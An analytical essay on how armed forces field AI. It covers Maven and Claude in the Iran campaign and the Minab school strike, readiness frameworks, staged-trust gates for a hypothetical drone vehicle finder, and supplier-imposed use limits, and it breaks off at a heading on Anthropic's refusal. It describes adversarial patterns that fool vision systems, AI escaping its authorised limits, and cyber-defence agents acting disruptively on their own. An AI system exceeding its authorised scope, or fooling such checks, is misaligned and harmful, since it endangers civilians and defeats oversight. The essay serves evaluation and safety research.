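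Success is measured mostly by speed and use. Stanley's office must track how quickly projects deploy, how long their operational cycles take, how much the tools are used, and their "mission impact". The last two measures will largely decide which tools keep their funding. Only mission impact could reflect whether a tool gives correct answers, and the memorandum doesn't define it. Usage is a poor substitute when superiors are counting it and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that usage had risen sharply by June, that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, and that nobody had yet settled whether the work it produced was any good.

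Hegseth describes a way of learning in which operators get the tools, engineers gather feedback "within days not years", and updates go out faster than the enemy can adapt. He also tells Stanley's office to write criteria for robust experimentation. But the public text sets no error rate at which a tool must be withdrawn.

### Releasing software in increments

The Pentagon already had a procedure that suits this approach. Its Software Acquisition Pathway, which dates from 2020, is one of the department's six procurement routes, and the department now requires it for projects that are mainly software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), by Lugo and Davis, describes its two phases. In the planning phase, a team writes strategies for areas such as testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, it builds a minimum viable product, the smallest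 version that is useful, and then adds to it in short cycles while users comment. A continuous authorisation to operate can spare the team a new security approval for every release.

The first release of the vehicle finder might draw boxes around vehicles only in daylight images of snow-free fields. A later release might add snow, and another might let an analyst delete a wrong box. The army would have something useful within months, and its analysts' complaints would help it decide what to build next.

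Lugo and Davis examined whether the rules for the pathway cover what AI needs by taking two invented programmes through the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was ordinary software for planning fuel-efficient flights. For each, they asked whether the rules gave a project team usable instructions on data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep and human oversight, and rated the coverage as explicit, partial or absent.

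The rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. For the targeting system, only the rules on testing earned the top rating, and they needed supplementary guidance from Stanley's office to earn it. The core instructions require a test strategy but are less specific about how to judge a system whose performance varies with conditions. A team that overlooked the supplement might test the targeting system like the flight planner, by checking that known inputs give the expected outputs.

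The rules only partly covered the other four areas, and two of the gaps matter especially for learning in use. The rules do not set how much performance must decline before a team retrains a model or seeks approval again, so a team may treat a major change to the model as a routine update. They also do not require a record of the data, model weights and settings behind each release. Without one, engineers may be unable to work out why a release failed or go back to the last version that worked.

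One person assigned all the ratings. The study also covers rules and invented programmes rather than real programmes, so it can't show how many teams fall into these gaps. Its collection of rules dates from November 2025, two months before Hegseth told Stanley's office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. That guidance includes the supplement that earned testing its top rating, and the office that issued the supplement now has to speed up delivery.

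### Maven in the war with Iran

Supporters of early fielding point above all to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts Project Maven's detections on one screen with radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system lets a user choose an aircraft or other weapon, order a strike and watch the effects.

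American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Stanley credits it with helping them strike more than 13,000 targets, a number the campaign reached in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September.

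The system also gave staff access to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But a source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people ran the targeting. Both accounts could be true if the summaries fed into the target lists. Neither includes a measure of how often Claude was wrong.

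The Pentagon's disclosures about performance concern speed and volume. Stanley writes that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and later that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. He presumably means different steps, but he defines neither. An earlier demonstration is easier to interpret. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

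Epic Fury showed that Maven can run at a huge scale in a real war, which no trial could have shown, and Stanley concludes that the question is no longer whether the technology works. But the campaign didn't show that the targets were right. It averaged about 340 targets a day, or about 13,000 in all. If one in a thousand was a mistake, American forces struck 13 wrong places, and if one in a hundred was, 130. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published anything that would let an outsider tell which error rate is closer to the truth, or compare it with the error rate of planners working without AI.

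In one publicly known mistake, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials, though later counts vary. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the building had been inside the base's perimeter until some time between 2013 and 2016.

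Most of what outsiders know about Maven's part in the strike comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that the reviewers blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays further details from the American press. An intelligence analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not linked to the main military database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

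Maven did not create the old database entry, and planners have made such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officers relied on outdated maps. But if the reports are right, users believed that Maven performed a check that it did not. Testers could have discovered this in an afternoon before the war by planting an old entry and watching whether the system or its users caught it.

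It's also unclear how much anyone has learned from the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon may have warned Maven's users privately, but if it hasn't, more than 100,000 people are using the system without knowing the most important lesson from its first big war.

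### The record since 2017

Maven's first years should be a good test of learning in use, because the Pentagon sent its software to Somalia, Iraq and Syria within months of starting the project. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked at Somalia with the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the next two years.

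Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders can't separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. The figures therefore don't show that Maven killed more civilians, but after years of use, the public still has no evidence that it has reduced civilian deaths, the outcome that matters most.

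*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) also describes one case from the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, an account the US military rejected. The detection was correct because there was a vehicle, so it would have counted as a success in a log of Maven's accuracy, whoever was inside.

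### Agent Network and Ukraine

Agent Network, the second pace-setting project, applies the same approach to AI agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". Stanley's office leads the project with three regional commands, and the project builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The Pentagon says the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

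The announcement doesn't name the testers, the standard that the agents have to meet or the consequence of failing it, and it includes no results. Richard and colleagues examined whether anyone could keep such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rest on eight assumptions, such as repeatable behaviour, and that AI agents weaken all of them. They conclude that existing methods can't support a general claim that such a system works. As methods mature, testers might support narrower claims, such as how it behaves in one tightly bounded kind of mission.

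Their conclusion partly favours early fielding, since they find that some of the evidence can only come from service. But they infer from this that the decision to field such a system has to be kept under review. Someone has to monitor the agents and remeasure their normal behaviour when it shifts, and the approval needs a named owner and conditions under which it expires. The Pentagon has not published any such conditions for Agent Network.

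Stanley's other model is Ukraine, which produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. He admires the low cost and, even more, the practice of finding problems at the front and quickly sending out fixes. He gives no figures for how often Ukrainian engineers update the AI in their drones or how much the updates help, so the comparison supports rapid iteration in general more than it supports any particular AI system. The comparison is also weaker for larger systems. If an update makes a cheap drone miss a tank, the unit loses $1,000 and can report the problem that evening, but any mistake by a targeting system that serves a whole theatre of war would do more harm.

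### Removing old safeguards before new ones exist

Kane and Chaudhry raise the most useful objection because they accept much of the case for fielding early. They think that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, and that testing a system once and then using it forever makes no sense for models that do many tasks and keep changing. But they object that the Pentagon has done the easy part, clearing away old checks, without building the staff, policies and facilities to evaluate the systems it now adopts so quickly.

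Kane and Chaudhry give several examples. In May, after a quarrel with Anthropic over usage limits, the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier AI models on its most secret networks to eight, without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or money, while again requiring new models within a month. The pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July. By mid-August, they write, the department had missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' progress.

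They also argue that haste is self-defeating, because if nobody has worked out where a model fails, its errors will eventually harm operators' work and they will stop using it. They cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. An operator needs to know which answers to check, and a month may be too short to find out.

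A supporter of early fielding can reply that the old checks provided very little protection. If the army learns almost nothing from a one-off test of a model that changes monthly, keeping the test until a better one exists delays fielding without improving safety. Waiting is also risky, because the forces meanwhile use an older model that may make more mistakes. And the Pentagon can't design good new checks without experience of the tools in use. CSET recommends deploying these tools to command centres during real operations, partly so that engineers get feedback, and placing data and evaluation support teams in the regional commands.

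This reply is convincing about the order of work. It seems right for evaluators to learn alongside users rather than wait for a complete new system of assurance. But the reply assumes that evaluators are available. CSET's support teams are only a recommendation, and the rules lack the triggers and release records that Lugo and Davis looked for. Stanley himself reports that GenAI.mil has over 1.2 million users and has delivered training to more than 30,000 people, about one in forty. On these figures, the department is certainly using AI early, but it may not be learning much from that use.

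### What learning in use requires

The first requirement for the vehicle finder is a log of which version drew each box, which video it came from, and what the analyst did next. A targeting system's log should also record whether AI contributed to each strike. The investigators in Somalia could not get that information, and without it even the Pentagon would struggle to tell whether a new version did better than the last.

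Analysts also have to report mistakes, and engineers have to act on them. Their reports will mostly concern false alarms, so the army could also have a second analyst search a random sample of the video without the tool's boxes. If that analyst finds 50 trucks and the tool had marked only 45 of them, the tool is missing at least about a tenth of what a person can see. This check takes some of the labour the tool was meant to save, but it gives the engineers examples of missed trucks as well as false alarms.

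Somebody must also be able to withdraw the tool, and the unit must be able to manage without it. Managing without it gets harder as the tool succeeds. A headquarters that has replaced 2,000 people with 20 can't switch its software off in the middle of a campaign, even if its commander has the formal power to do so. To be able to, it would need to keep some people in practice or keep an earlier version that it trusts. Maven may already be hard to withdraw, since Harper reports that the deputy secretary ordered it to be made a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year.

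Lastly, fielding a system early makes sense only if its users can survive its mistakes and learn from them. This depends more on the task than on the software. One use CSET proposes is resupplying artillery units with ammunition, where the main obstacle is that data is held in slides and local spreadsheets. A battery that receives the wrong shells will usually report it the same day, and the army can send another lorry and fix the tool. Resupply is therefore a good task for an immature system, provided that the battery isn't already under attack.

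## The case for extending trust in stages

People who favour extending trust in stages would steer every AI tool while it is still research, permit it first where its mistakes do little harm, and widen the permission as evidence comes in. An army might let an immature tool plan resupply long before it lets the tool help choose targets, because an artillery battery can survive a delivery of the wrong shells. The army must also be ready to narrow the permission again, because otherwise it is still fielding the tool early, only more slowly.

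*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea more exact. It proposes certifying pairs of a use and a context, and revising the list of permitted pairs as people learn more about the system. Its example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot in the street below. The same drone with the same software is more dangerous in a city, where concrete and steel weaken the signal, than in a suburb, where the signal is strong and the drone rarely has to land. A regulator could permit the drone in the suburb but not the city, or permit it in the city once it lands only on chosen rooftops.

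Bakirtzis and colleagues describe three kinds of testing, and a project can move between them in either direction. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory, often on simplified models of the system. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into real surroundings under close control and look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, ordinary users operate the system under observation, partly to catch cases where it works as designed but its designers and users define success differently.

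They compare this to drug approval, where a medicine goes first to a few patients under careful supervision and later to many. Drug approval shows that a regulator can run such a scheme, though they accept that it could not copy the procedures directly. The vehicle finder may also get a new model every week, whereas a drug stays the same molecule after approval.

### Why ordinary readiness levels mislead

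Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that technology readiness levels (TRLs) would mislead an army that used them as its stages and widened an AI system's permissions with each level. Browne is a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University. In their view, TRLs suit hardware, which usually fails in predictable and repeatable ways, so engineers can learn a lot from one good demonstration. An AI model might reach level 7 (a prototype in a real operational environment) and still fail on the first input that differs from its training data. The scale also doesn't measure the quality of that data or whether operators know when to doubt the output.

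A single level also means little unless you know how broad a job it covers. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, take this point from earlier work for the European Commission, which found that AI reaches the top levels only in narrow applications. The pipeline company's digger-spotting tool might deserve level 9, while a tool that finds any vehicle in any location from any drone might still be at level 4. A supplier who sells the second tool on the record of the first would mislead buyers, even if the first tool's rating is accurate.

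Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, rated hypothetical systems on an AI-specific scale, and those with high technology readiness levels (TRLs) often fell short. Vasquez and colleagues report that in case studies of this kind, a commercially mature system at TRL 9 could score as low as 1. Hypothetical systems can show what the TRL scale omits, but not how many real programmes have the problem.

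### Five dimensions of readiness

Browne and Bailey keep the idea of staged milestones and add five criteria. A system has to meet an acceptable minimum for each on its way to full deployment.

Alignment comes first in this proposal: what the system does must stay consistent with the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement. For example, a munition that circles while it looks for a target must respect a ceasefire and must not find creative reasons to go outside its authorised area. Testers would invent scenarios to provoke forbidden behaviour, and the system would fail if they succeeded. These tests can expose obvious misalignment but can't rule out less obvious kinds, and somebody still has to judge how much alignment is enough. Tight constraints may also make the system less useful.

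Justified confidence is the criterion closest to ordinary testing. The evidence has to include rates of misses and false alarms across many scenarios, and results under stress and with people using the system. Whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. Browne and Bailey admit that gathering this evidence may take thousands of simulated sorties and delay deployment, but they think it is worthwhile given the harm a failure in combat could cause.

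A system can also stop being ready after it enters service, for instance when somebody retrains it. Their governance criterion covers the arrangements for noticing and dealing with this, such as version control, independent audits, a way to switch the system off, a channel for operators' complaints, and contracts that let the military inspect and update the model. They suggest concrete indicators, such as a certificate from an independent test organisation or proof that a safety board's recommendations were carried out, because an organisation can have all these arrangements on paper without putting them into practice.

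Assessing data readiness would have revealed the vehicle finder's main weakness before anyone flew it. In Browne and Bailey's nearly identical example, a drone's vision system trained only on summer imagery would get a low rating for winter operations, so its developers would know what data to collect. Because some military data is scarce, a system trained mostly on simulated data might get a moderate rating on condition that its developers check it against real data as soon as they can.

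Finally, human readiness covers whether the people who will use the system have trained on it, know where it fails, and can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. An exercise is better evidence of this than a training certificate. Human readiness tends to lag behind the other criteria because operators need the real system or a good simulator to practise on. Browne and Bailey would accept a minimum level before first use, with key people trained and initial procedures written, and raise it during early operations.

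The paper recommends that an independent team do the rating, since developers are prone to optimism. It also allows a system to be deployed with one criterion only partly met if the need is urgent, provided that commanders know about the shortfall and act to reduce it. That is sensible in a war, but the paper doesn't specify how large a shortfall is acceptable or how long the exception lasts. It bases its case that the framework is workable on suitable existing tools and practices, such as simulators and red teams, rather than on a trial with a real programme.

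### An earlier scale for machine learning

Engineers had already tried to adapt readiness levels to machine-learning software. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) draws on experience at NASA and in industry to define ten levels, from 0 to 9. A project begins with theory, moves through small experiments on sample data, and at level 4 starts using real data from its intended application. At level 5, researchers hand the project over to a product team, and many projects stall there. At level 8, the finished system is tested in shadow mode, where it runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, and in canary tests, where a few users get a new version before the rest. Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring for drift.

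Each level ends with a review, and the panel grows as the stakes rise, from the head of the research team alone at level 0 to representatives of everyone with an interest in the system by level 8. A short document called the TRL Card stays with the project and records its data, assumptions and known weaknesses. The card for one program that examines brain tissue, for example, notes that a change of imaging source will require retraining the full model. An army would want the same warning about changing the cameras on its drones.

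The most useful idea in the scheme is the switchback, a planned return to a lower level. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or below. Lavin and colleagues describe a switchback in a project that looks for meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. A new training method had given slightly better results at level 8, but the team sent it back to level 7 for more work and carried on without it. The project also shows that a system's failures can be local, because in Australia and New Zealand the software mistook fireflies and other insects for meteors.

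These levels specify what engineers should do next, down to the quality of the code, more precisely than Browne and Bailey's later criteria do. But the developer holds most of the evidence, and Vasquez and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see it. Browne and Bailey's criteria give more weight to what the buyer has to get right, including training, doctrine and authority to intervene. An army could reasonably expect its supplier to follow the levels while it works through the five criteria itself.

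### Steering a tool at the research stage

Changes are easiest to make before much has been built, which is why Bakirtzis and colleagues want certification to cover design as well as deployment. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), on testing AI-enabled systems, also recommends involving testers early, because developers refine a model repeatedly. At this stage there may be no buyer to require these practices, but there is usually a funder who could.

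The UK's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds early-stage ideas for the MOD, has used its funding to increase the supply of people who look for failures in AI. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* describes its support since 2020 for Advai, a small company that tries to break AI systems rather than make them. The first projects developed ways to fool image and language software with changes that people would not notice. Advai then worked with Dstl on printable patterns that make a vision system misread or miss an object. According to Advai's chief executive, David Sully, a drone might mistake a van for a tree. The company says it can design these patterns without access to the model's inner workings and make them resemble existing patterns so that they need not look suspicious.

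The army using the vehicle finder would badly need this research, but a supplier keen to sell the tool has little reason to pay for it. However, the account comes from the funder and the company it funded. It gives no success rates for the patterns and names no military system that anyone changed or withdrew because of them. It is decent evidence that early money can build a testing business, but weak evidence that the money has made defence AI safer.

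A funder can also influence how a project team thinks about harm. Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl on rapid AI experiments for the Defence AI Centre, ran ethics and harm workshops at the start of projects and at later stages. Data scientists, engineers, user researchers and testers worked with MOD specialists and a data ethicist to list the proposed system's benefits and harms under each of the MOD's ethical principles, including harms from misuse or from using it somewhere new. The team then chose which remedies to include in the project plan. Some were model cards and plain-language statements about trust, while others affected the tests or the point at which a person had to make a decision.

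For the vehicle finder, someone in such a workshop might have asked what the tool does with an ambulance. The supplier could then have added ambulances to the training photographs with a few days' work. Kainos acknowledges that a team has to repeat the workshop whenever new uses appear or the tool becomes part of a larger product. This too is a supplier's description of its own method, and it includes no example of a workshop stopping a project and no comparison between projects that held workshops and projects that didn't.

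### Two processes for gathering the evidence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written by staff of the Pentagon's digital and AI office and two research organisations, sets out a three-phase process. In the preparation phase, developers describe the need, the system, its users and its foreseeable misuse. They write down the claims that people will have to believe, the kinds of evidence that would support each one, and the method for reviewing and accepting the result. They also have to plan at this stage how the system will be monitored later. They record all this in an assurance plan, along with who will do what, when and with what resources.

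To establish assurance, the team goes through repeated cycles of testing, analysis and repair, and checks that each repair worked. Early cycles may only explore what could go wrong, while later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The team uses the results to build an assurance case for each claim. The phase ends when the people named in the plan accept the main claim, that the system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk.

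After that, the team has to maintain assurance. It watches for drift and incidents, listens to operators, and makes sure every unit has the right version. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears. Any reassessment can send the project back to an earlier phase.

The process suits staged trust because its main claim is limited to a defined scope. A team could get the vehicle finder accepted for bare fields in daylight, then repeat the process for snow. But the framework doesn't set pass marks or prescribe test methods. Developers have to establish the criteria using their own organisation's guidance, so two teams could follow every step and accept very different levels of risk.

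The British example is Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year programme funded by Dstl to develop software agents that defend military networks against cyber-attack. Dstl split the building and evaluation of the agents into separate tracks. According to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the engineering firm Frazer-Nash led the first, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, worked on the second. The programme aims for "Full Auto" cyber defence, but the concepts ready for use by its final year support human defenders, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025).

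QinetiQ developed a six-phase test blueprint for Dstl. The public summary doesn't name the phases, but it describes repeated cycles in which evaluators identify and estimate the main risks, gather evidence to reduce uncertainty about them, and update the estimates. QinetiQ then tried the blueprint on agents trained by Frazer-Nash and two other firms. The agents first defended a simulated military communications network against two types of attacker, and the best performer moved on to a more realistic environment.

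The evaluators measured how well the network's users could still carry out their missions, which matters more to a commander than the number of attacks blocked. They compared the network with no attack and no agent, with an attack but no agent, and with an attack while the agent tried to restore it. They also ran the agent without an attack to see whether it did damage by itself. This check is important because an agent that cuts off a headquarters in response to a harmless login disrupts the mission as an attacker would.

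According to QinetiQ, the trial exposed gaps between the simulation and the more realistic environment, and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. The trial also showed that evaluators can learn something useful about agents they did not build. However, the company published no scores and listed "acceptance frameworks" among the work still to do. Dstl could therefore learn a good deal about an agent by using the blueprint, but there was not yet an agreed standard for allowing one onto a real network.

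*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which Dstl and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre funded, proposes more rigorous ways to train and evaluate cyber defence agents, still in abstract simulations. Tools eventually have to be used in real work, and *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trying advanced models in its own cyber defence, warns that artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

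### The vehicle finder at four gates

Suppose the army adopts four gates for the vehicle finder. At each gate, the army uses evidence from one kind of activity to decide whether the next can begin. The figures in the table are invented, and an army would set its own.

| Gate | Evidence | Permission gained | Trigger for going back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline data | On recordings that the supplier has never seen, the tool marks at least 95% of trucks in the setting under review | The tool runs on live video with its boxes hidden from the analysts | The supplier retrains the model or the army changes the camera: repeat the offline tests |
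| Shadow running | Over 300 hours, the tool marks at least 95% of the trucks that analysts find, with at most five false boxes an hour | Analysts in one unit see the boxes, and still search every frame | The tool marks fewer than 90% in any week: return to offline tests |
| Limited use with checks | Over three months, analysts with the tool find more of the army's own hidden trucks than analysts without it | Other trained units get the tool, and analysts may rely on it in approved settings | Analysts with the tool do worse than those without it in any setting: return to shadow running |
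| Wider use | A second analyst searches a random sample of video without the boxes and finds few missed trucks | The permission continues for six months | Misses rise above 5%, or the opponent changes camouflage: return to limited use and search every frame |

At the offline gate, the army tests the tool on recordings from its forty winter flights. It scores open fields and woods separately, because the tool's overall 96% looks good enough to pass even if the tool does poorly in one of them. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 trucks stood in the open and 400 under trees, and the tool marked 1,584 of the first group (99%) but only 336 of the second (84%). The woodland score is too low to pass, so the army sends that footage back to the supplier and takes the tool to the next stage for open fields only.

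During shadow running, the analysts find 900 trucks in the fields and the tool marks 870 of them, about 97%. It also correctly marks 80 trucks that the analysts missed, but nobody acts on those because nobody can see the tool's boxes at this stage. That is a drawback, and in a war the army might shorten the stage because of it. The 97% is probably slightly too high, because neither count includes trucks that both the tool and the analysts missed.

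Shadow running is safe because analysts can't see the tool's boxes, but this also means it can't show how the boxes would affect their work. The army tests this in limited use by parking trucks in places known only to the testers. Suppose analysts with the tool find 98% of the trucks in open fields, up from 90%, but only 70% of those at the edge of a wood, down from 80%, because they now focus on the boxes. The tool hasn't changed, but the drop still triggers a return to shadow running while the supplier shades the areas that the tool can't search reliably and the army retrains its analysts.

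Once the tool is in wider use, the army may want it for a new purpose, such as connecting it to a munition. The tool would then have to start again with offline data. The records from the earlier gates would help, but they would only cover the tool's work with analysts, so even a long record would not show that it can work without them.

### How fast permission can grow

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) make a mathematical case for expanding a new system's use slowly. Using self-driving cars as their example, they propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* a rollout in which each period of safe operation supports a larger one, while the risk stays acceptable.

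As a simplified example, suppose that offline tests have made the army 90% confident that the tool is free of some dangerous fault, but the army has no idea how often the fault would cause an error. Before the first flight, it can count on no more than a 90% chance of avoiding an error. Now suppose 1,000 hours pass without one. If x is the chance that a faulty tool would get through 1,000 hours without an error, the chance that the next 1,000 are also free of errors is (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x). The lowest this can be is about 97%, when x is about 0.49. A fault that causes frequent errors would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them very rarely will probably not cause one in the next 1,000 hours.

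If the army flies 10,000 more hours instead, the guaranteed figure falls to about 93%, which supports expanding use in modest steps. If the army had started out only 50% confident, the guaranteed figure for the next 1,000 hours would be just 83%. So work at the research stage remains useful after the tool enters service.

The calculation assumes that the tool and its surroundings stay the same, and that somebody would notice an error. But a weekly update changes the tool, and an error may go unnoticed in a field that looks empty. The people under the drone also bear the initial 10% risk while the army builds up its record, which is another reason to start with low-stakes uses.

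Poor records can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record that software failed but not how. In their example, a self-driving car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. A log that gave only the total would look the same if all four errors had been missed dangers. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The army's log should therefore record misses and false alarms separately, along with the weather and the terrain.

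### Where staged trust can fail

High readiness on one dimension doesn't make up for low readiness on another. If the vehicle finder scored 5 out of 5 on four of Browne and Bailey's criteria and 1 on data readiness, it would average 4.2 even though its training data included no snow. Vasquez and colleagues avoid this problem by using the lowest score as the overall rating. They apply this rule with a panel of language models that rates written descriptions of AI projects, and they tested the panel on graduate theses. Their method treats missing information as neutral and lowers the rating only when there is an explicit sign of a gap. That may be fair to a student who had no reason to discuss data rights, but a buyer who did the same would reward suppliers for leaving information out.

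Even using the lowest score as the overall score can mislead, because there is no reason to think that a 3 for data and a 3 for training represent the same danger. Two tolerable weaknesses can also combine into a serious one, as when the tool is poor at the edge of a wood and the analysts have stopped looking there. An army would probably do better to drop the single score and set a separate minimum on each dimension for each use. It can then test the tool and its operators together, as it does in limited use.

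A system that is ready for use in one unit may also not be ready in another. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which concerns public services, assesses whether one institution is prepared to deploy one AI system at a particular scope, including its legal position, infrastructure and staff. On this view, a second brigade can't rely on the first brigade's approval if its analysts have never used the tool. But it shouldn't have to repeat every stage. If it flies the same drone over similar terrain, the offline test results still apply and it could start with shadow running. A pipeline company with a different camera would need new offline tests before shadow running.

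Engineering methods may transfer from civilian to military use more easily than their readiness does. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) want to adapt techniques from cars, factories and power networks for military use. But they insist that the techniques first be tested against jamming and deliberate attack, which civilian developers had no reason to plan for.

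The most serious danger is that deadlines, rather than evidence, will decide when a system moves to the next stage. A team that has promised limited use by March will be tempted to judge February's evidence good enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that appeals to national security are weakening risk thresholds for AI, although safety-critical and defence systems have long had to meet thresholds that date from Cold War work on nuclear risk. Funding can add to the pressure. Sofia and colleagues describe AGILE, a €115 million EU fund that aims to get technology to armed forces within one to three years. Their own plan also assigns stages to years, with adversarial testing by 2027, incremental certification by 2029 and full validation by 2030. A research plan needs dates, but an army that treated them as permission to move to the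 next stage would be extending trust without regard to the evidence.

Withdrawing the tool also gets harder with every gate, because more units depend on it. The commander who withdraws it may have to explain why the army approved it.

Supporters of staged trust have some good replies to this. An army can write the triggers down before a trial starts, when nobody yet knows which result would be embarrassing. It can also set permissions to expire on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies renewing them. And it can make moving back a stage less drastic. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes several states between full deployment and a ban, including conditional deployment, restricted deployment and required repairs. A system can move up or down as the evidence changes. A commander who would never cancel the vehicle finder might agree to restrict it to open fields for a month.

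It is still unclear whether armies would use such triggers. The meteor project did send a feature back, but it faced no enemy and no minister was waiting for its results. QinetiQ, DASA and Kainos describe no defence tool that gained a permission and then lost it. To convince outsiders that it enforces its gates, an army could publish how many tools it had sent back through one, and why.

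## The case for limits set by the supplier

Proof first, early fielding and staged trust all leave the army to decide what the vehicle finder is ready to do. But the supplier could also set limits. If its own tests showed that the tool sometimes marks an ambulance as an army truck, the supplier might sell it for watching roads under a contract that forbids the army to connect it to a munition.

The best argument for letting a supplier limit how its AI system is used is that the supplier has usually seen the system fail in ways the buyer hasn't. Suppliers also tend to exaggerate what their products can do, so when one turns down paid work because its product isn't good enough, the buyer should probably take the warning seriously. However, the supplier knows less about the war than about its product. It may not know that a second sensor checks every target, or that the army's alternative is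 unguided artillery.

The opposing view is that an elected government should decide how its forces use what they buy, within the law. Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it can embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This matters more when the supplier is hard to replace. If one of eight suppliers refuses, the government is inconvenienced, but a refusal by its only supplier in the middle of a war comes close to a veto.

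### What Anthropic refused

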